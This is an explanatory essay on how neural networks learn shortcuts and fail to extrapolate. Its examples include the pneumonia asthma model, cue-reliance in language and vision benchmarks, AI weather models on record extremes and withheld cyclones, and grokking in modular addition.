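In the mid-1990s, a research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate method. On one dataset, neural networks reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple linear method. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived.

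Another method in the project produced readable if-then rules, including one that said patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The researchers asked the project's doctors about this rule. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an account published by the American Association for the Advancement of Science, reports that the doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor but thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than the average patient. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. A model that decided admissions might have denied such patients the intensive care that had lowered their risk.

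The logistic regression model had learned the same pattern, but the researchers could easily correct it by changing the weight on asthma from negative to zero or positive. They assumed that the neural networks had learned it too and knew of possible repairs, such as removing asthma from the inputs. But nobody could read the networks to look for other dangerous patterns. For example, if pregnant women had also received especially intensive treatment, the networks might have learned to rate them as lower risk. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression for use with patients, despite its lower accuracy.

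Caruana and colleagues later applied a more accurate kind of readable model to data on 14,199 of the patients. The model adds up a separate curve for each feature and a few terms for pairs of features, so an expert can inspect each part as a graph, then delete or redraw it. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression on the same data. It found the asthma pattern again. It also associated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with lower risk, and the researchers suspected that earlier or more intensive care explained these two patterns as well.

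The asthma pattern could arise without either skew, because the data recorded who died after treatment, while the hospitals wanted to know who would be in danger without it. A test set from the same hospitals would have contained the same pattern, and adding more patients would only have made it look more certain. The researchers noticed the problem because they could read the rule and knew enough about asthma to doubt it.

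### When a shortcut is good evidence

Whether a pattern is a shortcut depends on what people use the model for. Caruana (2022) considers the pneumonia model a good one for health insurers, who want to predict deaths under the care that patients actually receive. An insurer that "corrected" the asthma weight would make its forecasts worse.

Some misleading features are also useful for the intended task. If fog hides an animal's outline, grass is a good reason to guess that the animal is a cow, because cows usually stand on grass. Nagarajan and colleagues show that when the true feature is noisy, the most accurate classifier for the training distribution must also use the misleading one. People use context too, and Geirhos and colleagues note that we react faster to objects in their expected surroundings, although we depend on the surroundings much less than networks do.

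Discouraging shortcuts can therefore lower accuracy on ordinary cases. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 124 misleading patterns on 15 large models that answer questions about pictures. Extra training on artificial examples helped models with patterns not in those examples, but reduced their overall performance. A shortcut can be the best choice for the training distribution. It does harm when the system meets a different mix of cases, or when someone uses its predictions to decide on a treatment that was already being given when the data were collected.

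### Do large pretrained models rely on shortcuts less?

Models trained on billions of examples might rely less on shortcuts than the small networks above, because they have seen many more exceptions, such as cows on beaches. Recent measurements only partly support this idea.

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) compared 194 models that match pictures with captions. In the hardest test, the models had to distinguish city cars from country cars when both the background and a nearby object, such as a traffic light or a cow, could point to the wrong answer. Each model was scored on its accuracy for the combination of car, background and object it handled worst. Model size had a correlation of 0.05 with this score and 0.68 with performance on ordinary image recognition, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical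 rankings. In comparisons where only size varied, larger models averaged 4.2 points lower on the car test. The amount of training data predicted the score better, with a correlation of 0.41. Careful selection of the data also seemed to help, although the models trained on selected data often differed in other ways. The largest model had 3.6 billion parameters, which is small compared with current chatbots.

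*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) provides the most direct evidence for language models. It tests whether models can tell if one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In MNLI, a widely used collection of such problems, words like "not" and "never" in the second sentence often signal a contradiction. A simple classifier given only the second sentence scored 54.3%, well above the one third expected by chance. When the researchers deleted every noun, models that answered directly kept between 36% and 72% of their advantage over chance on MNLI. They kept only 14% to 29% on ANLI, a collection of problems written to fool strong models. Size made little difference on MNLI, where the 7-billion-parameter and 32-billion-parameter versions of one model kept 68% and 70%.

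Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also built new problems that no model could have seen in training. When the nouns were deleted, all eight language models kept more of their advantage on problems in the style of MNLI than on problems designed to lack MNLI's verbal cues. This was true even of Grok 4.7, which reasons before answering and had shown almost no gap between MNLI and ANLI. With the nouns restored, the models' accuracy on the problems without cues was between 93% and 98%. The models can evidently use the cues when other information is missing and do without them when it is present. Deleting words doesn't show whether they rely on the cues or the other information when both are available.

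The same caution applies to models that interpret images. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models the questions from six visual benchmarks without the pictures. The models kept on average 70–80% of their normal accuracy, though some of this came from lucky guesses, which the figure doesn't correct for. A text-only model with 3 billion parameters, trained on the questions of a chest X-ray benchmark, beat radiologists by more than 10% on average without seeing an X-ray. These results show that the benchmarks contain shortcuts, but not that the leading models ignore pictures when they have them. In *Chimera* (2025), some of the 15 open models tested were about as good at recognising the items in a diagram without seeing it as with it.

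The evidence of harm is clearer when a model has all the information it needs but still answers wrongly because of a superficial feature. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) looked for such cases in models from several leading companies. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 13. The researchers used a program that searches for failures, so their counts don't measure how common these errors are in ordinary use. But prompts that caused an error usually still did so after rewording.

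Murray and colleagues traced some causes in Tülu 3, an open model with public training data. The word "elucidate" appeared about 2,000 times in that data, and 85% of those uses were in a single set of programming exercises. The model sometimes answered formally worded questions with unwanted computer code. Putting logic questions into a format from another part of the training data lowered the model's accuracy by 14%, while a comparison model's accuracy hardly changed.

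The data also contained about 250 examples that corrected false claims about inventions, such as that James Watt invented the aeroplane. When asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, Tülu 3 denied that Franklin had invented it. The researchers trained new versions with fewer of these corrections, or with added questions about real inventors and their inventions. Both changes made the models less likely to deny true claims, and every version still rejected more than 90% of the false ones.

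## Extrapolation: what a network does beyond its data, tested on record-breaking weather

The third premise is that the learned function departs from the rule beyond the data. A short calculation shows how this happens in small networks. Some of the best evidence for large networks comes from weather forecasting, because record-breaking weather regularly falls outside the range of AI models' training data for that place and month.

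### Why the curve turns into a straight line

Many networks consist of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Such a unit computes max(0, wx + b), which is zero on one side of the point x = −b/w and a sloping straight line on the other. A network with one layer of these units multiplies each output by a weight and adds them up:

f(x) = c + Σ aⱼ · max(0, wⱼx + bⱼ).

The graph of f consists of straight pieces joined at kinks, with at most one kink per unit. Beyond the last kink, every unit stays either at zero or on its sloping line, so the graph continues in a straight line. Extra layers allow more kinks, but the number is still finite.

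Suppose such a network learns y = x² from examples with x between −1 and 1. Within that range it can follow the curve closely by using many short pieces. If a piece of width h has both ends on the curve, the gap between them is at most h²/4, which is 0.01 for h = 0.2. The slope of x² at x = 1 is 2, so the last piece has a slope near 2. Continuing it gives

f(x) ≈ 1 + 2(x − 1),

which is 5 at x = 3, where the true value is 9. The error is x² − 1 − 2(x − 1) = (x − 1)², so it grows from 4 at x = 3 to 81 at x = 10. The falling-stone model made the same kind of error, because the distance a stone falls also grows with the square of the time.

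More examples from the same range improve the fit only within that range. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained 12-unit networks to fit x² and raised the number of examples from 5 to 150. The error within the range fell from 0.399 to 0.052, although the number of kinks in use rose only from 10 to 12. The extra examples mainly helped the network place its kinks better.

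The calculation assumes that the last kink lies close to the data, but a finite number of kinks guarantees only that the graph eventually becomes straight, possibly far away. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proves that for very wide networks with two layers of weights, trained by gradient descent, the slope along any direction from the origin approaches a constant, with a deviation that shrinks in proportion to 1/t at distance t. In the paper's experiments with other widths and depths, a straight line fitted the predictions outside the training range almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.99.

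Such networks can therefore extrapolate well if the true rule is a straight line. Xu and colleagues found that their networks failed on quadratic, cosine and square-root functions but succeeded on linear ones, provided the training data extended in every direction from the origin. When one input was always positive in training, or never varied, the predictions could go wrong outside the training data. They connect this to shortcuts. If camels appear only in deserts, the data lack some combinations of animal and background, and so don't extend in every direction.

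Networks built from other units extrapolate differently. *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks* (2022) notes that a network of tanh units tends towards a constant, because each unit levels off at both ends. Rocha and colleagues found that networks of GELUs, a smooth relative of the ReLU, made predictions that diverged from the true curve on both sides. Xu and colleagues also tried units that square their input. A two-layer network of these continued x² correctly, but a four-layer one did not, because squaring a square produces higher powers. The correct extrapolation depended on someone choosing a unit that resembled the rule.

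### Drift towards a constant guess

Networks that process pictures or text often behave differently. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that predictions tended to move towards the best constant guess as inputs became less like the training data. This guess is the single answer that would give the lowest average training loss if it were used for every input. With a squared-error loss, it is the average of the training labels, which would be 1/3 for x² with examples spread evenly between −1 and 1. For a classifier, it is the frequency of each class in the training data.

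This pattern appeared in eight datasets, with three loss functions and both convolutional networks and transformers. The test sets included rotated digits, noisy photographs, sketches in place of photographs, and product reviews from a different source. The researchers measured how unfamiliar each test set was by training a separate small model to tell it apart from the training set. The more easily the small model could tell the two apart, the closer the main network's predictions were to the constant.

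Kang and colleagues traced the drift to the weights, which after training respond strongly to only a few directions in the network's internal signals. Unfamiliar inputs produce signals that lie largely outside those directions, so the signals shrink from layer to layer. The output then comes mostly from the biases, the constants each layer adds regardless of the input, and is close to the best constant guess.

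The two findings probably concern inputs that differ from the training data in different ways. In the x² task, the input grows along a direction that the network uses, so the signal it produces in the network grows too. A rotated digit has the same range of pixel values as an upright one, but it forms patterns that the weights hardly respond to.

The drift also bears on the fourth premise, because a classifier that moves towards the class frequencies becomes less confident, which can serve as a warning. Kang and colleagues used this deliberately by training networks to predict a reward of 1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common classes, the best constant guess for the reward of naming any class is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5. This is below the 0 for declining, so a network that drifts to the constant declines. The method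 worked well in their tests, but they also found exceptions, including inputs that an attacker had designed, and could not yet state exactly when the drift occurs.

A default that is safe for a classifier may be dangerous in weather forecasting. If a model shifted its forecasts towards average conditions whenever the weather became unusual, it would miss the storms and heatwaves that people most need to know about.

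### What counts as outside the data

With one input, values outside the training range are easy to identify. With several inputs, researchers often define the range as the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the training points. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argued that a new point almost never falls inside the hull when there are more than about 100 inputs, far fewer than the thousands in a small photograph.

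The reason is that most of the volume of a high-dimensional shape lies near its boundary, as *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) explains. If a square inside a larger one has 90% of its width, it covers 81% of its area. In 100 dimensions, the equivalent share is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%. By this definition, networks extrapolate on nearly every ordinary test picture, including the ones they classify correctly, so extrapolation alone can't explain their failures.

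Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that researchers should look at the last hidden layer, where the network has condensed its input into features. Most test points did lie inside the hull of the training points in that layer, but closeness to the training points predicted accuracy better than being inside the hull. The third premise therefore makes most sense as a claim about the features on which the answer depends. That makes it harder to test, because an input that looks unusual to a person may have familiar features, and vice versa.

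### Removing the strong cyclones

Conventional weather forecasts come from programs that solve the equations of motion for the atmosphere. AI weather models instead learn from records of past weather. Most take the current state of the atmosphere, predict the state six or twelve hours later, and feed that prediction back in to forecast further ahead. Their main source of training data is ERA5, a reconstruction of global weather from before 1979 onward that combines observations with a physics-based model. The laws of physics therefore shaped the training examples, much as game rules shaped MuZero's, but the AI models studied most closely here contain none of those laws.

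Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, controlled what one such model, FourCastNet, had seen. A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but absent from the record. They prepared five versions of the ERA5 data for 1979–2015:

- Full contained everything.
- NoTC left out every moment when the air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. Lower pressure means a stronger storm, so this removed roughly all tropical cyclones of Categories 3 to 5, along with a quarter of the data.
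- Rand left out a random quarter of the data but kept the strong cyclones.
- NoWP left out strong cyclones in the Western Pacific only.
- NoNA left out strong cyclones in the North Atlantic only.

They trained five networks on each version from different random starting weights, 25 in all. They tested the networks on the 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 that reached Category 5 in ERA5, meaning a pressure below 970 hectopascals. Each network forecast each storm from 51 slightly different starting states.

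For Hurricane Lee in 2023, nearly all forecasts from the Full and Rand networks had the pressure falling below 970 hectopascals, although about a day late. Every forecast from the noTC networks had the storm weakening at first and then slowly strengthening again, and none had the pressure falling below 980 in five days. The other storms followed the same pattern. When Sun and colleagues started the noTC networks from a moment when the storm was already stronger than anything tropical in their training data, the networks forecast that it would weaken. A few runs reached 970, but only because the simulation had become unstable. This return towards familiar intensities resembles the drift to a constant more than the straight-line continuation.

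The Rand networks rule out the smaller amount of data as the cause. The noTC networks did about as well as the others on global weather, on weaker cyclones and on the paths of the strong ones, so the usual scores would not have revealed the fault. Nothing in the noTC networks' output indicated that it was unreliable. People relying on these forecasts would have prepared for a Category 3 storm when a Category 5 was coming.

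The noTC data still contained many pressures below 988 hectopascals, because storms outside the tropics often reach them, but these examples did not help the network forecast Category 5 cyclones. Storms outside the tropics draw their energy from temperature contrasts between air masses, while tropical cyclones draw theirs from heat released by condensing water, and the two have different patterns of wind and pressure. The forecast could fail even if each individual value in a Category 5 cyclone had appeared in the training data.

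Training on strong cyclones from another ocean did help. The noWP and noNA networks forecast that every test storm would intensify in the basin whose strong storms were left out of training, and many of their forecasts reached pressures well below 970 hectopascals. For three of the 13 Western Pacific storms, the noWP networks did about as well as the Full ones. This transfer between oceans surprised Sun and colleagues, because the inputs implicitly reveal the location and a network could have learned separate patterns for each ocean. They suggest that the remaining gap with the Full networks may reflect the smaller number of strong storms in training.

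### Right intensity, wrong physics

Sun and colleagues also checked whether the forecasts obeyed a physical law. Above the lowest kilometre or so of a tropical cyclone, the pressure force pulling air inwards roughly balances the forces pushing it outwards as it circles. This gradient-wind balance is

g · ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + f·V,

where r is the distance from the centre, V the wind speed, g the acceleration due to gravity and f a number that reflects the Earth's rotation at that latitude. Z is the height at which the air has a given pressure. At 20 degrees north and 50 kilometres from the centre, a wind of 60 metres per second requires Z to rise by about 7.6 metres per kilometre outwards. At 30 metres per second, it should rise by only about 2 metres.

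The balance held in ERA5, but the forecasts violated it within about 200 kilometres of the centre. The Full networks forecast the storms fairly well, yet they followed the balance no more closely than the noTC networks, which failed to forecast the storms. The Full networks had learned to predict a cyclone's strength without learning how its wind and pressure must be related.

The successful networks also lacked the law, so its absence can't explain why the others failed. Sun and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to the missing examples and doubt that enforcing the balance would be enough to fix it.

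Their experiment covered one model and one type of storm. They chose FourCastNet because it was the first leading AI weather model that outsiders could train. Each network still took about a week to train on four graphics processors. They expect newer models to have the same weakness because the newer models learn in a similar way, but they did not train any.

### Record-breaking days in 2018 and 2020

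*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) tested finished models on a much larger set of events. The study divided the land surface outside Antarctica into 244,450 grid cells and counted a record whenever a cell was hotter, colder or windier than at any time in the same calendar month from 1979 to 2017. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records.

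Three leading AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, had smaller wind errors over all days in 2020 than HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. GraphCast and FuXi also had smaller temperature errors. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had the smallest errors at almost every lead time, the interval between a forecast and the weather it predicts. Its advantage was largest for forecasts a few days ahead. The pattern was the same in 2018.

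The AI models forecast too few records and underestimated how extreme they were. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if there were a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data. HRES's errors grew much less. Zhang and colleagues concluded that current AI models have a structural problem with extrapolation, whereas physical equations hold beyond past extremes.

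Their test counts a case as extrapolation if at least one variable lies outside its own training range. This is common for the atmosphere as a whole. The 162,751 heat records fell on 732 time points, two per day, with an average of about 220 grid cells at each, so a model that failed whenever one of its inputs broke a local record would fail all the time.

### Why a perfect average forecast misses extremes

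Suppose that on certain summer mornings, all the available information leaves two equally likely afternoon highs, 36°C and 42°C. The local record is 40°C. A forecaster who must give one number and wants the lowest average squared error should choose 39°C, which gives an average squared error of 9, compared with 18 for either 36°C or 42°C. Over all such days, the forecast is 3°C too high half the time and 3°C too low the other half, so its errors average to zero.

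On every day that broke the record, the temperature was 42°C, so the forecast was 3 degrees too low, although nobody could have produced a better average. The forecaster also never predicted a record, although one occurred on half the days.

On other mornings, the two possible outcomes might be 34°C and 44°C. The best forecast is still 39°C. So the forecast is 3 degrees too low when the weather breaks the record by 2 degrees, and 5 degrees too low when it breaks it by 4. The shortfall grows with the margin, as it did for the AI models, even though nothing limits what the forecaster can predict. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) proved more generally that, with the same information, raising the threshold for what counts as extreme never reduces the average shortfall.

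Judging forecasters only on days that turned out extreme gives them a reason to predict extremes all the time, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. In the first example, a forecaster who predicted 42°C every day would be exactly right on the record days and 6 degrees too high on the others.

Squared-error training teaches GraphCast and similar models to predict the average of the possible outcomes, whereas HRES simulates one possible future, which in the example could be 36°C or 42°C. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* that comparing the two is unfair, because a model trained to predict the average will give muted forecasts of extremes.

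The argument explains the underprediction and its growth, but not all of HRES's lead. If HRES picked one of the two outcomes at random, it would be exactly right on half the record days and 6 degrees too low on the rest. It would also be 3 degrees too low on average, but its root-mean-square error, the measure Zhang and colleagues used, would be 4.2 instead of 3, so something else must have helped it. In 2022 data, Wessel and colleagues found that on record days HRES was above the average of the centre's other simulations in more than 80% of cases, while a random pick from evenly spread outcomes would be above it about half the time.

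Zhang and colleagues added tests to address the dilemma. They compared false alarms with missed records at many thresholds, and repeated the comparison on cases where both HRES and a version of GraphCast had forecast a record. HRES did better in these tests too.

### Which record of the weather is right

Part of the remaining difference comes from the data used to judge the forecasts. Weather is not measured everywhere, so researchers compare forecasts with a reconstruction of it. Zhang and colleagues followed the usual practice of judging the AI models against ERA5, and HRES against HRES-fc0, the starting states of its own forecasts. In a separate test, they used HRES-fc0 to judge both HRES and versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather adapted for live use, and HRES still performed better.

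Van Velthoven and colleagues tried both references on a coarser grid. The table gives the root-mean-square errors of two-day forecasts for the heat and wind records set in 2020 according to ERA5. For each type of record, the two columns cover the same cases and forecasts and differ only in the reference used to measure the error.

| Model | Heat, judged by ERA5 (°C) | Heat, judged by HRES-fc0 (°C) | Wind, judged by ERA5 (m/s) | Wind, judged by HRES-fc0 (m/s) |
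|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 | 0.87 | 1.35 | 1.16 |
| GraphCast | 1.42 | 1.40 | 1.59 | 1.51 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 | 1.42 | 1.60 | 1.53 |
| FuXi | 1.42 | 1.49 | 1.50 | 1.43 |

For heat, the AI models, which were trained on ERA5, do better than HRES when forecasts are scored against ERA5, but HRES does better when they are scored against its own starting states. For wind, HRES has the smallest error either way. The ranking for heat also reversed on cases that both HRES and an AI model had forecast as records, so the forecaster's dilemma can't explain the reversal.

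The two reference datasets, ERA5 and HRES-fc0, often disagree about whether a record occurred. For 2022, Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 record-heat cases in ERA5 and 795,818 in HRES-fc0, but only 317,268 in both. Much of the disagreement therefore concerns differences of about a degree between two reconstructions.

### Scoring the information in a forecast

*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, June 2026) proposed another way to compare forecasts that have different aims. The method first converts each single-number forecast into a set of probabilities, based on what happened after similar forecasts from the same model. In the example above, a forecast of 39°C would become a 50% chance of 42°C. The only condition is that a higher forecast must shift the probabilities towards higher values. The method then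 scores the probabilities for extreme values on all days, so that false alarms count as well as misses.

After this treatment, GraphCast beat HRES on temperature, wind speed, air pressure and rainfall for every type of record and every lead time from one to ten days, measured against ERA5 data for 2020. GraphCast's forecasts were too mild, but they still contained more information than HRES's about when extremes would occur.

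The method measures potential performance, because it uses the 2020 outcomes both to convert the forecasts and to score them. A forecaster in 2020 would have had only earlier years to use for the conversion. When Biegert and colleagues converted the Pangu-Weather and HRES forecasts using 2018 and 2019, the ranking of the two stayed largely the same for the most extreme 1% of values at either end. They also report a parallel study of 2022 records, in which all models started from the same data and were judged against it. In that study, HRES was still best at short lead times after conversion, but it was no longer consistently ahead.

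### Forecasts that give a range of outcomes

Newer AI models avoid the problem of averages by producing an ensemble, a set of several dozen forecasts that should cover the possible outcomes. Weather services already do this with physics-based models. In October 2026, two studies compared the two kinds of ensemble.

Wessel and colleagues tested WeatherNext 2 and an operational version of GenCast, both from Google DeepMind, against the European centre's physics-based ensemble of 50 forecasts. They looked at forecasts of heat over land in 2022, made up to five days ahead. Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of the heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble. The share was 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for GenCast. When London broke its record on 19 July 2022, the temperature was above all 50 physics-based forecasts made 12 and 36 hours earlier.

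These shares exaggerate the advantage of learned models over physics-based ones. A standard statistical correction, fitted to the physics-based ensemble's forecasts from 2018 and 2019, reduced the ensemble's share of missed records to 9–16%. The ensemble's original range of forecasts was too narrow, and widening it eliminated most of the misses. The shares are also calculated only from days when a record was broken, so they are subject to the forecaster's dilemma, since an ensemble that always included absurdly high temperatures would miss no records.

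Other results from the same study don't have this weakness. One uses the Brier score, which is the average squared difference, over all days, between the forecast probability of an event and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if it didn't). For heat records three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 improved on the original physics-based ensemble by 24%, GenCast by 21%, and the statistical correction by 14%. WeatherNext 2 also forecast about the right number of records, whereas 48% more records were set than the original ensemble had predicted.

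The results again depended on the choice of reference data. These figures use HRES-fc0, which was part of both AI models' training data. Against ERA5, the AI models' advantage was inconsistent, and the physics-based ensemble had better Brier scores for records at midnight Greenwich time. Wessel and colleagues therefore turned to measurements from 5,778 weather stations, which neither AI model had learned from directly. The AI ensembles missed 50–52% of the station records entirely, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based ensemble, a much smaller lead than on the grid.

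Van Velthoven and colleagues compared forecasts of heat, cold and wind in 2022 from four AI ensembles and the physics-based one, two to ten days ahead. Their score covered both the chance of a record and its size, and included days without a record. Measured against ERA5, the AI ensembles were 18–34% better for heat and 34–41% better for cold at two days ahead. The advantage shrank at longer lead times, to 2–10% for heat at ten days.

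They then raised the threshold from breaking the record to beating it by two standard deviations of the local yearly extremes. For heat, the advantage at two days grew to between 55% and 62%. Most of the gain came from fewer false alarms, so it is weak evidence that the networks extrapolate well. The physics-based ensemble forecast such extreme heat about eight times as often as it occurred. There were only 28 actual cases, counting each grid cell and time separately, and on those WeatherNext 2's forecasts were 18% worse than the physics-based ensemble's. For cold, all four AI ensembles did better than the physics-based ensemble on the extreme cases themselves.

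### Wind and cyclones

The results for wind are weaker. Two days ahead, three of the four AI ensembles in Van Velthoven and colleagues' study beat the physics-based ensemble on wind records by 16–19%, but the fourth, a reduced version of GenCast, was 29% worse. For the most extreme winds ten days ahead, WeatherNext 2 and another model, U-Cast, were about 5% worse than the physics-based ensemble. Only one AI model did better throughout. Among single forecasts, HRES had smaller errors than the AI models on observed wind records with either reference. However, that comparison includes only the days when records occurred. On winds that both HRES and the AI models had forecast as records, the AI models did better when judged by ERA5.

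In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested AI ensembles on 178 tropical cyclones and found a similar division. FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, forecast a storm's position better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms they could compare in 2025. But both FGN and GenCast underestimated the strongest winds, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference on average.

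A cyclone's position is easier to forecast than its intensity, because large-scale winds steer the cyclone and these are not rare. The noTC networks forecast positions well too. The weak winds in their forecasts could come from a failure to extrapolate or from the training data. ERA5 underestimates the strongest winds in cyclones, so a model that reproduces ERA5 accurately will underestimate them too. The AI models produced intensities close to those in ERA5 even after further training on HRES-fc0.

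Chalumeau and colleagues also examined how the strongest wind in each forecast storm was related to its lowest pressure. After they removed differences in overall strength, the relation in FGN and GenCast matched the one in HRES-fc0. This is a looser test than gradient-wind balance, which must hold at each distance from the centre, so the match doesn't show that the newer models satisfy the balance that FourCastNet violated.

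### Local records and events without precedent

A local record often resembles weather in the training data from another place or time of year. London had never exceeded 40°C before 2022, but such temperatures are common in Delhi, and the AI models learned from both places. Because the studies define records by calendar month, a January heat record may also be cooler than a normal day in May. Zhang and colleagues mention that GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented rainfall in 2024 well, possibly because similar rain had fallen elsewhere.

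The comparisons of record-breaking weather by Zhang, Biegert, Wessel, Van Velthoven and their colleagues all test local records. The test of the noWP and noNA networks was similar, since their training data included strong cyclones in other oceans, and they partly succeeded. Only the noTC networks were tested on a type of event missing from their training data everywhere on Earth, and they failed on all 20 storms.

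The replies of 2026 therefore weaken the claim that AI models can't forecast local records, especially of heat, but not the findings of the cyclone experiment. Wessel and colleagues say their results do not rule out limits to extrapolation, and they recommend testing for such limits by removing extreme events from the training data and retraining the models. None of the replies reports this test for the newer ensembles, so the evidence on weather without any precedent still comes from one early model and one kind of storm.

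## When training finds the rule by itself

Some trained networks follow the intended rule on cases that were not in their training data. They are the best evidence against the second and third premises, which are that training finds an easier pattern and that this pattern differs from the rule outside that data. How strong this evidence is depends on what it means for a network to have a rule.

### Correct answers and internal procedures

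Saying that a network has a rule could mean that it gives the right output for every possible input, or that it contains a procedure that computes the rule. A printed table of all sums of two one-digit numbers is always right but contains no procedure for adding. A student who knows the procedure for long division can still get wrong answers by losing track of the remainder.

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) borrow two conditions from philosophy for what counts as an internal representation. The network's internal states must have the same structure as the thing they represent, and the network must use those states to produce its output. Researchers can test the second condition by altering the states and checking whether the output changes to match.

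A high score on ordinary tests doesn't establish either condition. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) give the example of a game in which players drop discs into the seven columns of a grid, and any column that isn't full is a legal move. If the grid is 1,000 rows high, a program that picks columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions. They also proved that a model has fully recovered the rules if it allows exactly the legal moves in every position, but the random program shows that coming close to this standard guarantees very little.

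### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found that a small network gave correct answers and had learned a procedure for computing them. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, they trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113. This works like adding hours on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2, except that the numbers run from 0 to 112 before starting again. The network received each number as a one-hot code, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

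The network soon answered every training pair correctly but did badly on the others, so it had memorised its examples. After about 10,000 passes through the training set, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late success grokking. By examining the weights, Nanda and colleagues worked out how the trained network adds a and b:

1. It turns each number into an angle. For a frequency k, the number a becomes the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. The network stores the angle as cos(wa) and sin(wa).
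2. It adds the two angles with the identities cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb). A sum of 113 or more needs no special treatment, because a full turn leads back to the start.
3. For every possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a+b−c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.
4. It adds up the results for five frequencies and chooses the c with the highest total.

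One frequency would leave too little margin between right and wrong answers. With k = 14 alone, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer, because 14 × 8 = 112 is one short of 113. With equal weights on the network's five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), the same wrong answer scores about 1.4, while the right one scores 5.

To check this account, the researchers deleted parts of the network's output. Deleting any of the five frequencies made the predictions much worse. Deleting everything else reduced the loss by 70%, so the network was using the rotations, and the rest of the output was making its predictions slightly worse.

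### Why memorising gave way

The rotations developed gradually, although test accuracy rose suddenly. The network memorised the training answers until about pass 1,400. Between then and pass 9,400, the rotations formed and the network used them more and more for the training pairs, but its test accuracy stayed low. It then lost the memorised answers, and test accuracy rose.

Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay, which favours the rotations because they solve the task with smaller weights than memorising does. The networks never grokked without weight decay or a similar technique. They generalised without the delay when there were enough training pairs.

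Training still favoured the simpler solution, consistent with the second premise, but here that solution was the rule. Weight decay doesn't always have this effect. In the bracket-matching experiments, it pushed some models away from the nested rule. The addition network is also weak evidence against the third premise, because it never had to extrapolate. Each number appeared in dozens of training pairs, and the network has no input for any number above 112.

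Networks have since learned related tasks in similar ways. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) examined multiplication modulo a prime number, where every number except 0 is a power of a single base, so two numbers can be multiplied by adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 = 3² and 6 = 3³, so 2 × 6 = 3⁵ = 5. The network learned to convert multiplication into addition in this way. Earlier studies had found no simple procedure because they used a mathematical tool suited to addition. Failing to find a rule inside a network is therefore weak evidence that the rule is absent.

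*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found grokking and similar periodic features in an image generator that added numbers shown as pictures. However, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which different training settings led to different mechanisms for the same addition task.

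### Pointer Value Retrieval

*Pointer Value Retrieval* (Zhang, Raghu and colleagues, 2021) tested a rule with two steps. The input is a row of 11 digits, and the first digit points to one of the other ten. In the simplest version, the answer is the digit it points to. In harder versions, the network must add that digit to one or more of its neighbours and give the last digit of the sum.

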